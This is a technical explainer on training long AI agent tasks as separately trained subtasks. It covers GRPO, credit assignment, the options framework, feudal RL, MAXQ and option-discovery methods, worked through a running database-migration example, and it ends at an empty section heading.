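# Training Long AI Agent Tasks as Separately Trained Subtasks

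## What it means to train a long task in parts

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by letting it try something, grading the result with a scoring rule, and making well-graded behaviour more likely. AI developers use it to turn large language models into agents, which work on a job over many steps by running commands, reading files or searching the web, and reacting to the results. The agent in *T1* (2026), which operates a command-line terminal, may take more than 300 steps on a single task. Attempts of that length take a lot of computation to produce, and one grade at the end gives little information about which steps mattered.

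One way to train an agent on a long task is to divide the task into shorter subtasks and use that division in training, for instance by rewarding each subtask or by giving different subtasks to different models. The open question is whether learning to do the subtasks well is enough to do the whole task well.

A coding agent might move a web service to a new database in four stages. First it maps the schema, finding out what tables and columns the old database has and how they relate. Then it writes the migration, a script that copies the data across. Next it updates the callers, the places in the service's code that read from or write to the database. Finally, it gets the full test suite to pass. The whole task is the complete job, judged by whether the test suite passes. Each stage can be a subtask, with its own start and end and usually its own reward. A subtask's subgoal is the result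 it should reach, such as a correct schema map.

### Policies, rollouts and advantages

The policy is the part of the system that chooses what to do. Formally, it is a probability distribution π(a | s) over actions a, given the current state s. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself. The environment is everything the policy acts on, here a sealed-off computer holding the code, the two databases and the tests. A turn is one model response together with the environment's reply. *PEARL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the prompt, the response and the reply join to form the next prompt, so the text that the model must read grows with every turn. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task, recorded for training. The horizon is the number of steps or turns from the start of the task to its end. An outcome reward is a single reward given at the end of the task,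 here 1 when the test suite passes and 0 when it fails.

Most current methods learn from rollouts by following the policy gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters so that the expected reward rises. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, write the common algorithms in one form, an average over rollouts of

Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · (Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) − bₜ)

The gradient of the log-probability gives the direction that makes action aₜ more likely. The bracketed term scales the step and determines whether it makes the action more or less likely. Q̂ estimates the reward that follows the action, and the baseline bₜ is roughly the reward expected before the action is chosen.

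Ideally, that bracket is the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). The value function V(s) is the expected reward from state s onwards under the current policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward after taking action a in that state. Suppose the database agent succeeds in 30% of its attempts, but in 50% of those where it gets the schema map right. If we treat the whole schema stage as one action, a correct map has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. V and Q can't be read directly from a language model, so algorithms have to estimate them, and the algorithms differ largely in how they do it.

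### GRPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older standard algorithm, trains a second network to predict V at every token, a token being the word or word fragment that a language model writes at each step. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives two reasons for dropping that network. It is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token receives a reward. The replacement is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of G rollouts from the same prompt and lets the group supply the baseline:

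Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

If the agent attempts the database move four times, and attempts 1 and 2 pass the tests while 3 and 4 fail, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. The standard deviation is also 0.5 if it is calculated by dividing by the group size, as in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026). Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would be +1.73 and each failure's would be −0.58. Lopsided groups thus produce larger advantages, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists among GRPO's biases. Some versions of GRPO, including the one in Zhang's survey of credit assignment, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), don't divide by the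 standard deviation, so the four advantages in the first example become +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5.

GRPO applies this one number to every token the model wrote in the rollout. Suppose attempt 3 mapped the schema correctly and copied every row, but updated only 39 of 40 callers. Its correct schema map gets −1, the same as the missed caller. Attempt 1 may have passed after spending thirty turns reading irrelevant log files, and those turns get +1. Such errors tend to average out over many groups, because good schema maps turn up more often in attempts that pass. Long tasks are difficult because this averaging takes so many groups.

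### Why long tasks give a weak and costly signal

The *DeepSeekMath* experiments used GRPO on mathematics questions, with 64 answers per question and at most 1,024 tokens per answer. Zhang estimates that an attempt at a task from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real repairs to software projects, takes 20 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens. At that length, builders can run fewer attempts per prompt, and fewer of them succeed.

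If all four attempts at the database move fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. *Tev* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) calculates that at a 5% success rate, this happens to 66% of groups of eight. Near misses do not help, because an attempt that solves dozens of subproblems and fails the last one gets the same zero as an attempt that made no progress. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of outcome rewards in general.

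*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) argues that a pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. It carries a full bit only when the agent passes half the time, and about 0.29 bits when the agent passes 5% of the time. The essay's guess is that o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, wrote about a million tokens per attempt on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. The model may learn less from a grade than the information it carries, and the essay acknowledges that grades for partial success could raise the one-bit limit.

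Groups with both passes and failures have a different weakness. GRPO's baseline estimates the chance of success at the start of the task and stays fixed for every later turn, even though the real chance changes. For the database agent, the real chance might be 30% at the start, 60% once the migration script works and 5% once the agent has deleted a table it still needed. The gap between the baseline and the real chance adds noise to the update without biasing it. Jiang and colleagues prove that the added variance grows with the square of the distance from the best baseline. In their experiment with a search agent, the gap could become much larger when they allowed more turns. Their GRPO training was stable at short horizons and unstable at long ones. PPO stayed stable but learned more slowly, because its value network needs time to become useful.

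How fast the noise grows with the horizon is not fully settled. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) derives roughly linear growth, under stated assumptions, for one component of the variance. Jiang and colleagues write that the variance of the final reward following a given action can grow exponentially. But the variance of a reward that is either 0 or 1 cannot exceed one quarter, so the exponential claim makes more sense for noise relative to signal, which Fu and colleagues analyse. It seems safer to follow Zhang, who rejects any universal multiplier because the variance also depends on the baseline, on how actions correlate and on which rollouts the policy produces.

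A single coding attempt can take hours, according to *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). When Zhu and colleagues trained a small open model on SWE-bench, generating attempts took 81.8% of the running time, even with four times as many GPUs (the processors that run AI models) generating attempts as updating the model. Going from 16 to 24 GPUs cut the time spent generating attempts by only 10.3%. The turns within an attempt have to run one after another, and the slowest attempts hold up the rest. *Heddle* (2026) reports a case in which the slowest attempt took more than four times as long as the median.

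Yao and He (2026) report in *FlashNext-RL* that each update in a software-engineering run took an average of 22.4 minutes on 32 GPUs, or about twelve GPU-hours. The system collected 1,393 rollouts per update and trained on 1,026 of them, because it discards any group whose rewards are all equal. The median rollout had 29,000 tokens, well below Zhang's range for SWE-bench.

Outcome-only training on long tasks can still work. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, standard GRPO raised an open model's score from 62.7% to 74.5% on SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard, a set of difficult software repairs. The same training lowered the model's score from 49.4% to 39.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks.

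### What a builder can split

A builder can split the reward, the credit, the policy or the training run without splitting the others.

Splitting the reward means rewarding each stage of a task while one model still makes complete attempts. The database agent could receive some reward for a correct schema map and more for a script that copies every row. Hu and colleagues train this way on tasks such as repairing a messy retail data warehouse. They grade the agent's files for each stage against a hidden answer key and give a reward of 1 for a pass plus up to 0.25 for progress. In one group of eight attempts, five ran out of room in the model's context, two submitted an incomplete warehouse, and one built a complete warehouse but never submitted it. An outcome reward would have been zero for all eight. Counting progress made the scores differ, so GRPO could compare the attempts. All the tokens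 in an attempt still shared one advantage, so credit was not split by stage.

Credit assignment means determining which decisions deserve credit or blame for a result. A builder can keep the single pass-or-fail grade and divide only the credit for it, so that the missed caller gets more of the blame than the good schema map. *Self-Credit* (2026) starts from a binary reward for the final answer and rescales credit within the GRPO group. The method doesn't require a check for each stage, but it does require some way to estimate what each turn contributed. Dividing the credit for an unchanged outcome reward need not change the goal of training, whereas stage rewards can, and Hu and colleagues say that theirs deliberately do.

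With a split policy, one component decides what to do next and another does it. In *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a high-level policy decides once every K steps and a low-level policy acts in between, which cuts the high-level policy's effective horizon from T to T/K. If the database move takes 200 turns and K is 50, the high-level policy makes four decisions. The low-level policy still has to act for 50 turns between decisions, and it receives its own reward, so this design splits the reward as well.

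A training run is split when attempts cover only part of the task, or when one component learns while another is frozen (kept unchanged). For example, the database agent could practise updating callers on a saved copy of the machine where the first two stages are already complete. Liu and colleagues save both the disk and the agent's conversation after every turn. In training, each group of eight consists of two full attempts and six continuations, three from a saved point in each attempt. When both full attempts fail, the model uses the test feedback to pick the points to return to. The method trains one policy with one pass-or-fail grade. The trained model reached 84.3% on SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard, against 74.5% for standard GRPO on the same training tasks, and each training step took 39.5% less time. Some of the improvement in score may come from the extra feedback, since standard GRPO learns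 only from the grade.

Any of these splits can leave a fault that the checks on individual stages miss. Suppose the old database stores local times and the new one is designed for universal time. The schema map lists every column, the script copies every row, and every caller runs, so each stage passes its check. But the full test suite fails because the service now shows appointments two hours late. A subtask reward covers only what its author thought to check, and a component trained alone starts only from the states its builder supplied.

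### The choices, in order

The builder of the database agent first needs a way to describe a subtask, including where it may start, how the agent acts inside it and what ends it. The options framework, a formal model of reusable skills, provides one. The builder then has to decide where to divide the task. A programmer would divide it at the four stages, though a learning system might find other places. Each subtask then needs a reward, and the builder has to decide how far to trust a check that covers less than the test suite does. Finally, the builder has to assign credit within each subtask, because forty turns of updating callers is still a lot for one grade to cover.

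The builder then decides which model does what. One model can set its own subgoals and carry them out, or an orchestrator can split the task and delegate the parts to subagents, which are model instances that each work in their own context. The subagents can stay frozen while the orchestrator learns, or both can learn from the same attempts at the whole task. Next, the builder has to put the parts together, test whether they combine on jobs that differ from their training, and run the whole task to look for faults like the two-hour error. Finally, the builder has to compare the total compute, including the stage checks, saved machine states and any extra models, with the compute needed to train on the whole task from the start.

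## Options and other formal models of subtasks

An option is the formal version of a skill, and it has three parts. The initiation set I contains the states where the option may start. The internal policy π chooses the actions while the option runs. The termination condition β gives the probability β(s) that the option stops when it reaches state s. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999), Sutton, Precup and Singh give the example of opening a door. The option may start wherever there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob and turn it, and it stops when the door is open. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) still uses this definition.

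For the database agent, an option for updating callers could start in any state where the migration script works. It would search and edit the code, and stop once every caller used the new database. It could also stop if something unexpected happened, such as the database going offline, so the agent could choose its next option.

An option's internal policy only has to work in states where the option may start or continue. A builder who trains the option for updating callers on its own can therefore ignore every state in which the script is still broken. This only helps if the earlier stages end inside that option's initiation set, the states where it may start.

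Some options need to stop after a fixed time, for instance after 50 turns without success. A stopping rule based only on the current state can't count turns, so Sutton and colleagues also allow semi-Markov options, which can depend on everything that has happened since the option started, but nothing before that. The framework treats a single action as an option that lasts one step, so an agent can choose between running one command and starting a 40-turn subtask.

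### Why choosing among options gives a semi-Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. In each state the agent picks an action, and one step later it receives a reward and arrives in a new state. The probabilities of each reward and new state depend only on the current state and the action. An agent that chooses among options makes decisions at irregular intervals, since one option might take 3 turns and the next 60. Its decisions form a semi-Markov decision process, or SMDP, an MDP whose actions can take varying amounts of time.

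For this to be true, the starting state and the chosen option must determine the expected reward along the way and the probabilities of where the option ends and how long it takes. Sutton and colleagues prove that they do for any fixed set of options in an MDP. The next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, and the option's decisions depend only on what has happened since it started, so earlier events can affect the result only through the starting state.

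This works only if the options stay fixed. If the policy that updates callers is still learning, choosing it in the same state will give different results later in training, so the agent's old estimates of its value will be wrong.

An agent can learn which option to choose with a version of Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, o) of the reward that follows from choosing option o in state s and choosing as well as possible afterwards. Whenever an option ends, the agent updates its estimate:

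Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α[R + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)]

- s is the state where the option started, and o is the option.
- s′ is the state where it ended, and k is the number of steps it took.
- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
- R is the reward collected while the option ran, with each reward discounted back to the start: r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ.
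- max Q(s′, o′) is the highest estimate among the options o′ that may start in s′.
- α is the step size, which sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence.

Suppose the database agent's estimate for the option of writing the migration script is 0.5. The option takes 20 turns, and on the last turn the agent gets a reward of 0.2 because the script copies every row. The best option in the resulting state has an estimated value of 0.7. With γ = 0.99, R is 0.99¹⁹ × 0.2 ≈ 0.165, and the discounted value of the resulting state is 0.99²⁰ × 0.7 ≈ 0.573. The total is 0.738, which is 0.238 above the old estimate. With α = 0.1, the estimate rises by a tenth of that difference, to about 0.524. If the option had taken 60 turns, the total would have been 0.494, and the estimate would have fallen slightly.

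A single update carries information back across all 20 turns. Sutton and colleagues show the effect in a grid of four rooms, where each move goes in the intended direction two times out of three. When they planned with single moves, accurate values spread from the goal by one cell per iteration. They then added options that take the agent from anywhere in a room to one of its doorways. With these options and a goal in a doorway, every cell had an accurate value after two iterations.

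The same experiment shows how a fixed set of options can limit an agent. When Sutton and colleagues put the goal in the middle of a room, an agent with just the doorway options could reach it only by chance as it walked between doorways. It learned faster at first than an agent that used single moves, but ended up performing worse. Adding the single moves to the doorway options removed this limit.

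An agent can also abandon an option early if, at any step, it estimates that choosing again has a higher value than continuing. Sutton and colleagues prove that this improves on running every option to its end. To abandon subtasks early, the database agent would need value estimates for states within a subtask as well as at its boundaries.

### Feudal reinforcement learning

With the update above, the agent learns which option to choose, but somebody must already have supplied the options. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1993) train both a manager, which sets tasks, and a worker, which learns to carry them out. The worker may itself manage other workers. The task it is given becomes part of its state, so the same worker can learn different behaviour for different tasks.

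A manager rewards its worker for obeying, even if the manager's own task then fails, and gives it nothing for disobeying, even if the task succeeds. Dayan and Hinton call this reward hiding. It lets workers become competent before the system has ever completed the whole task, when an outcome reward provides no information. But the database agent's worker would also earn full reward for deleting the old tables when ordered to, even if some callers still needed them, and only the manager's reward would reflect the mistake.

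Dayan and Hinton also hide information, giving a manager only as much detail about the state as its own choices require and not telling a worker what its manager's task is.

Dayan and Hinton tested the design in a maze of 32 by 32 squares. They divided the maze into quarters, divided each quarter into quarters, and so on. A manager could order a move to a neighbouring region or a search of the current one. The feudal system was slower than ordinary Q-learning at first, because it wasted many moves on orders that were impossible or came in the wrong place. Later it learned much faster. When they moved the goal, the system was again slow at first, because it kept searching the old place. It then explored efficiently, because its workers had already learned how to get around. They warn that they did little to tune either system, so the size of the difference doesn't mean much.

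The design has two drawbacks. Each worker must learn to follow every order its manager might give, including useless ones, so the approach is better suited to tasks that keep changing. A manager that sees only the region also cannot distinguish between two squares within it, even when they lead to different places. Dayan and Hinton write that this loss of detail can make a problem impossible to solve.

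### MAXQ

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 1999) defines a subtask by its goal and leaves the policy to be learned. The programmer specifies when the subtask ends, which actions or smaller subtasks it may use, and a pseudo-reward for each state in which it can end. A pseudo-reward is an extra reward, used only within the subtask, that makes some endings preferable to others. The subtasks form a graph with the whole task at the root and single actions at the leaves. Two subtasks can share a smaller one, so the graph is not always a tree.

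MAXQ splits the value of an action along this tree. If subtask i calls a smaller subtask a in state s, then

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V(a, s) is the expected reward while a runs. The completion function C(i, s, a) is the expected reward from the end of a to the end of i, discounted back to when a began. V(a, s) is split in the same way, and so on down to single actions.

Dietterich's example is a taxi on a small grid. Every action has a reward of −1, and delivering the passenger adds a reward of 20. The passenger is one square north of the taxi, and the destination is seven moves from the passenger. The root task calls a subtask for getting the passenger, which calls a navigation subtask, which moves the taxi north. That move is worth −1 and completes the navigation, so the navigation subtask's completion value is 0. Getting the passenger still requires a pickup, so that subtask's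 completion value is −1. Delivering the passenger then takes seven moves and a drop-off, so the root's completion value is 20 − 8 = 12. The sum, −1 + 0 − 1 + 12 = 10, is the value of the whole task from the starting state.

The split is useful because the agent can leave out part of the world's state when learning each subtask. Navigation depends on the taxi's location and destination, but not on whether it has a passenger, so the agent can learn navigation once and use it for both pickup and delivery. Dietterich calculates that without such omissions, MAXQ would have to store 14,000 numbers for this small problem, compared with 3,000 for ordinary Q-learning.

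### The two-door example

A policy trained on one subtask without regard to the rest of the task can make choices that are worse for the whole task. Suppose a robot must leave a room and then reach a goal in as few steps as possible. Door A is 3 steps from the robot and 10 from the goal, while door B is 5 steps from the robot and 4 from the goal. A policy trained only to leave the room quickly would choose door A, which makes the whole route 13 steps instead of 9.

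The programmer creates one subtask for leaving the room and another for reaching the goal. If both doors count equally as success, the first subtask learns to use door A, because it is 3 steps away and door B is 5. The second subtask then takes the shortest path from door A. The robot takes 13 steps in all, although going through door B would have taken 9.

Each subtask's learned policy is the best one for its own rewards, given the policies of the smaller subtasks it calls. Dietterich calls such a solution recursively optimal. A hierarchically optimal solution earns the most reward on the whole task among the policies the hierarchy allows. In this example, that solution leaves by door B, which the hierarchy permits but the reward for leaving quickly discourages. Even a hierarchically optimal solution can earn less reward than the best possible solution, as happened with the doorway options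 when the goal was in the middle of a room.

The repair is to give each door a pseudo-reward equal to the value of what follows.

| | Door A | Door B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for leaving the room | −3 | −5 |
| Pseudo-reward at the door | −10 | −4 |
| Total that the leaving subtask maximises | −13 | −9 |

The optimal policy for the leaving subtask now uses door B, and the recursively optimal solution is also hierarchically optimal. Dietterich fixes a similar maze in the same way, with pseudo-rewards of −2 and −6 at the two doors.

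The root must leave these pseudo-rewards out of its own calculation, or it would count the four steps after door B twice and value that route at −13 instead of −9. Dietterich's learning algorithm therefore keeps two completion functions for each subtask. The one that includes the pseudo-reward guides choices inside the subtask, and the one without it supplies the values that the parent uses.

To set the pseudo-rewards, the programmer has to know how much reward the robot can expect after each exit. Only the difference between the doors affects the choice, and from this starting point any advantage of more than 2 for door B makes the robot choose it. Other starting points can require a larger advantage. A robot 1 step from door A and 6 from door B should still use door B, because that route takes 10 steps in total and the route through door A takes 11. If the programmer guessed an advantage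 of 3, this robot would wrongly use door A. The true difference of 6 makes the robot choose correctly from anywhere in the room.

But the value after each exit is part of the solution to the whole task, which the programmer hoped not to have to work out. One can start with a guess, solve the subtasks, use the solution to improve the guess, and repeat. Dietterich notes that this isn't always faster than solving the original problem without a hierarchy. In practice, he gave good exits a pseudo-reward of 0 and bad ones a large penalty, such as −100. This works when some exits are simply wrong, but it can't rank two acceptable ones.

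Another fix is to make "leave by door A" and "leave by door B" separate subtasks. The root then chooses between them using the reward for the whole task, and each subtask only has to find the quickest way to its own door. A subtask with only one possible end state can't end in the wrong one. This is why, as Dietterich found, the problem went unnoticed in earlier work, where each subtask had a single end state.

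Software subtasks rarely have only one possible end state. In the database move, the stage's check accepts both a migration script that keeps local times and one that converts them, so the two scripts are like two doors with the same pseudo-reward. If keeping local times takes fewer turns, training on that stage alone will favour it.

### Passing the value of an exit down to the subtask

The advantage of recursive optimality is that a subtask that doesn't depend on its surroundings can be reused. If the goal moves close to door A, pseudo-rewards of −10 and −4 will send the robot the wrong way. A subtask of leaving by the nearest door will be useful in both cases, though it won't always be optimal. To be optimal for both goal positions, a policy for leaving the room has to depend on where the goal is.

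Other researchers preferred to keep hierarchical optimality. In *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines* (Parr and Russell, 1997), the programmer writes a program that limits the agent's choices, and the agent learns to make the choices that remain. *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Andre and Russell, 2000) extended the idea to a fuller programming language, with subroutines, interrupts and memory. Andre and Russell's ALisp language adds a third term to MAXQ's two, for the reward expected after the current subroutine ends. With this term, the agent's decision accounts for the reward it would lose by choosing door A, but the term can depend on almost everything that happens later, so it is hard to learn.

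*A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* (Marthi, Russell and Andre, 2012) avoids learning this term separately. The parent already estimates how good each situation will be when its subroutine returns, so it can pass those estimates down. The subroutine only needs to learn how its choices affect where it ends up. It can leave out anything it can't influence or that makes no difference to the parent. In the paper's example, a taxi driver who owns shares can ignore the stock market while choosing a street.

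In their taxi experiment, the recursively optimal version too often took generous passengers to remote places, because it counted the fare but not the taxi's poor position afterwards. The version that passed values down avoided this mistake and learned slightly faster than the one that learned the third term directly. An orchestrator could do something similar by telling a subagent which properties of its result will matter later, such as how it stores times.

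### How the models fit language-model agents

Most parts of an option have a counterpart in a language-model agent.

| Formal part | Counterpart in the agent |
|---|---|
| State s | The text in the model's context, and the machine it works on |
| Option o | A subgoal in text, or a stored skill |
| Initiation set I | A description of when to use the skill |
| Internal policy π | The model working on the subgoal, or a script |
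| Termination condition β | A test, a decision to change subgoal, or a subagent's final report |
| Policy that chooses options | A planner or orchestrator |

*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent skills, explicitly compares skills to options. It defines a skill by when it applies, how it acts and when it stops, and adds an interface with a name, inputs and outputs so that other programs can call it. In *Skill-Pro* (2026), all three parts of the option are written descriptions that the model interprets. This makes a skill easy to write and read, but its initiation set, the situations in which it can start, is only as precise as the model's interpretation of the description.

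#### Subgoals in free text

The update for Q(s, o) takes a maximum over the available options, which is simple in the grid of four rooms because there are only eight doorway options. A model that writes its own subgoals can write a practically unlimited number of them and may never write the same one twice. *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore borrows the structure of options without a fixed list. At each turn, the model decides whether to keep its current subgoal or switch, writes a new one if it switches, and then acts. The decision to switch takes the place of β. *HiPER* trains all three decisions with policy gradients, which don't require a maximum over possible subgoals.

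It is harder to tell when an agent has finished "understand the schema" than when a robot has reached a doorway. Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, retrained HiPER with a small model of 0.6 billion parameters. By the end of training, the model was replacing a subgoal that had lasted only one turn on 55% of turns in a household simulation and 60% in a shopping simulation. When every subgoal lasts one turn, k is always 1, and the agent is back to choosing one action at a time, with a subgoal label added to each. They then penalised switching too early and keeping a subgoal too long, which brought the average subgoal to 4.0 turns in the household simulation and 2.9 in the shopping simulation. They ran each test only three times, and larger models may behave differently.

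#### Hidden state

The proof that options form an SMDP assumes the agent can observe the full state, but a coding agent observes only the output of its commands. For example, a half-copied database may look complete in a list of tables. An orchestrator that receives only the message "migration finished" has even less information about the database.

Steckelmacher, Roijers and colleagues (2017) study this problem in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs with Memoryless Options and Option-Observation Initiation Sets*, using a robot that collects objects from two terminals. The robot can tell whether a terminal is full or empty only when it is close to that terminal. At its base, where it must choose a terminal, its observations are the same whichever terminal it has just visited. The researchers prove that ordinary options without memory cannot represent some simple policies that a controller with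 memory can, such as alternating between two actions when every observation is identical.

They solve this by letting the initiation set depend on which option has just ended. The robot has one option for returning from a full green terminal and another for returning from an empty one. Both drive the same way, but only the option for the full terminal allows the robot to go back to green next. The database agent could likewise have separate endings for "copied every row" and "copied the rows but skipped some errors", each allowing different next steps. This only works if the subagent notices the errors and the builder has thought of the distinction.

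#### Context as state

A builder can also treat the agent's whole history as its state. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues, for example, define the state as the current observation plus the interaction history. The history contains everything the agent has seen, so a decision based on it satisfies the formal definition even when parts of the machine are hidden. But long histories almost never repeat, so the agent can't estimate a state's value by averaging over many visits and has to rely on the model to recognise when different histories are alike.

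A subtask's starting point also becomes harder to define. The caller-updating option might begin with the same files on disk in two attempts, but with a short context in one and 150 turns of earlier work in the other. For a language model these are different starting states, and training on one may not prepare it for the other. Liu and colleagues' method, described earlier, avoids this mismatch by restoring the agent's conversation along with the disk.

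A fresh subagent with short instructions has a simpler starting state and a smaller context. This resembles information hiding in feudal reinforcement learning and the way MAXQ ignores irrelevant parts of the world. Dietterich allows a subtask to ignore a variable only if it doesn't affect the rewards or the other variables that the subtask depends on. A builder can check this condition in a taxi problem with 500 states. In a large codebase, the person or model writing the instructions has to judge what the subagent can safely do without, and may leave out a necessary detail, such as how to handle time zones.

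## Choosing or discovering the subtasks

People can write the subtasks, a language model can propose them, or an algorithm can find them in records of an agent's behaviour. The options framework can describe subtasks from any of these sources, but it has no rule for where to divide a task.

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, defines option discovery as constructing all three parts of every option. There are so many possible combinations that most methods fix some parts in advance, for example by letting every option start anywhere. According to the overview, discovery can take more attempts and computation than learning the task without a hierarchy. It can still be worthwhile if many later tasks use the same subtasks, or if recorded demonstrations or a pretrained model already provide part of the answer.

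### Subtasks written by people

To write the four stages of the database move, a programmer needs to know how such moves usually go and how to check each stage. This takes a skilled person's time for every new type of job but uses no training compute.

A bad division can show up in several ways. Every stage may pass its check while the whole task fails, as with the appointments that were two hours late. Nearly all failures may occur in one stage, which suggests that the stage is still too long. The division may also rule out a better way of working. For example, an experienced engineer might update one caller to learn how the service uses dates before writing the migration script. An agent that must finish the script before it touches a caller can't learn to do this.

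### Subtasks found by an algorithm

Discovery algorithms need a lot of experience in one environment, and most need some way to recognise that two states are the same or similar. Researchers developed the main methods in mazes and simulated robots, where experience is easy to collect and states are easy to compare.

#### Bottleneck states

A bottleneck is a state that many successful routes pass through, such as a doorway between two rooms. McGovern and Barto (2001) look for bottlenecks by comparing successful and failed attempts:

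1. The agent makes many attempts, and the algorithm records which states each one visits.
2. The algorithm gives a high score to states that appear in most successes and few failures.
3. It discards states close to the start or the goal, which successful attempts visit anyway, and keeps those that score well repeatedly.
4. It creates an option for each remaining state. The option may start in states that came shortly before the bottleneck, and its policy learns from a reward for reaching it.

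Suppose the database agent makes 100 attempts and succeeds in 30. All 30 successes pass through a state where the script copies every row, and so do 20 of the 70 failures. A simple score for this state is the proportion of successes that reach it minus the proportion of failures that do, which is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71. The agent opens the configuration file in all 100 attempts, so that step scores 0.

The comparison requires successful runs, which are scarce on the tasks that builders most want to divide. Other algorithms avoid the need for successes by building a graph of states and looking for the few that connect two dense regions. A coding agent's states almost never repeat, however, so someone must first choose which features define a state, such as "all rows copied", and that choice is already much of the work of choosing the subtasks.

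#### Eigenoptions

Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017) find subtasks from the shape of the state graph, without needing successes or rewards. Their method starts from the graph Laplacian, L = D − A. The matrix A records which states are one step apart, and the diagonal matrix D records how many neighbours each state has. An eigenvector of L assigns a number e(s) to every state. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues change slowly between neighbouring states, so they identify the long directions in the graph.

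Each of these eigenvectors, e, defines an option. The reward for moving from s to s′ is e(s′) − e(s), and the option stops where no further movement could earn more reward. Reversing the signs of e gives a second option that goes in the opposite direction.

In a corridor of four states, the slowest-changing eigenvector after the constant one assigns them −0.65, −0.27, 0.27 and 0.65. The three moves from left to right give rewards of 0.38, 0.54 and 0.38, and moving back loses the same amounts. The option therefore takes the agent to the right-hand end and stops. Such options help an agent explore by taking it to distant states it would rarely reach by random moves.

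Distance in the graph may be unrelated to the task. If the database agent can create thousands of log files one at a time, the state with the most log files is very far from the start. An eigenoption might lead there, and the agent would pass through many states without getting closer to passing the test suite.

#### Option-critic

Bottleneck and eigenoption methods pick subgoals first, then train policies to reach them. Option-critic (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2017) learns the options' policies, their stopping rules and how to choose among them together, from the reward for the whole task. The builder specifies only the number of options.

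The stopping rule is the fragile part. Suppose option o is running when the agent arrives in state s′. In the notation of *Discovering Temporal Structure*, slightly simplified, the value of arriving there is

U(o, s′) = (1 − β(s′, o)) · Q(s′, o) + β(s′, o) · V(s′)

Here β is the probability of stopping, Q is the value of continuing with o, and V is the value of choosing again. The derivative of U with respect to β is V(s′) − Q(s′, o), so training makes stopping more likely wherever choosing again looks better than continuing.

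If the agent always chooses the best option, V is the highest Q among the options and the derivative can't be negative, so training can shorten an option but never lengthen it. Suppose continuing to update callers has an estimated value of 0.60 and another option has 0.62. The difference may be noise, but it still raises the probability of stopping. Over many updates the options shrink towards a single step, much like the one-turn subgoals in Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues' retrained HiPER.

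An option can also grow longer during training until it fills the whole episode. If the agent sometimes picks worse options, V averages their values with the best option's, so the best option's Q is higher than V and training makes that option less likely to stop. Because a neural network can represent a policy for the entire task, one option can become the best in every state and run from start to finish, while the others get little practice.

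A common remedy is to penalize switching. With a penalty of 0.05, the apparent gain of 0.02 becomes a loss of 0.03, and the agent continues updating callers. A penalty of 0.5 might prevent it from ever switching. The builder has to tune this number, and so partly decides how long a subtask should be. The builder can detect either collapse early in training by tracking the average length of an option and the share of time each one runs.

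#### Diversity-based skills

In *Diversity Is All You Need*, or DIAYN, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2019) train skills without any task reward. They look for skills that a second network can tell apart by the states they visit. Their objective is

I(S; Z) + H(A | S) − I(A; Z | S)

where Z is the skill's label, S the state and A the action. The mutual information I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S) measures how much seeing a state reduces uncertainty about which skill is running. The entropy H(A | S) rewards varied actions. The last term removes credit for skills that are recognisable only from their actions, since two skills that press different keys and change nothing are of no use.

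In each round of training, the algorithm draws a skill label z at random and the policy π(a | s, z) acts. A network called the discriminator then estimates the probability q(z | s) that this skill produced the state s. The policy receives the reward log q(z | s) − log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of drawing that label, plus a bonus for varied actions. With 50 equally likely skills, p(z) is 0.02. If the discriminator gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, the reward before the bonus is ln(0.5/0.02) ≈ 3.2. If it gives all 50 labels equal probability, the reward before the bonus is 0.

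*Discovering Temporal Structure* points out that this kind of objective only requires the skills to be distinguishable. The database agent could earn a high reward with 50 skills that each create an empty file with a different name. More diversity wouldn't fix this, because the objective contains no information about which differences matter.

### Subtasks proposed by a language model

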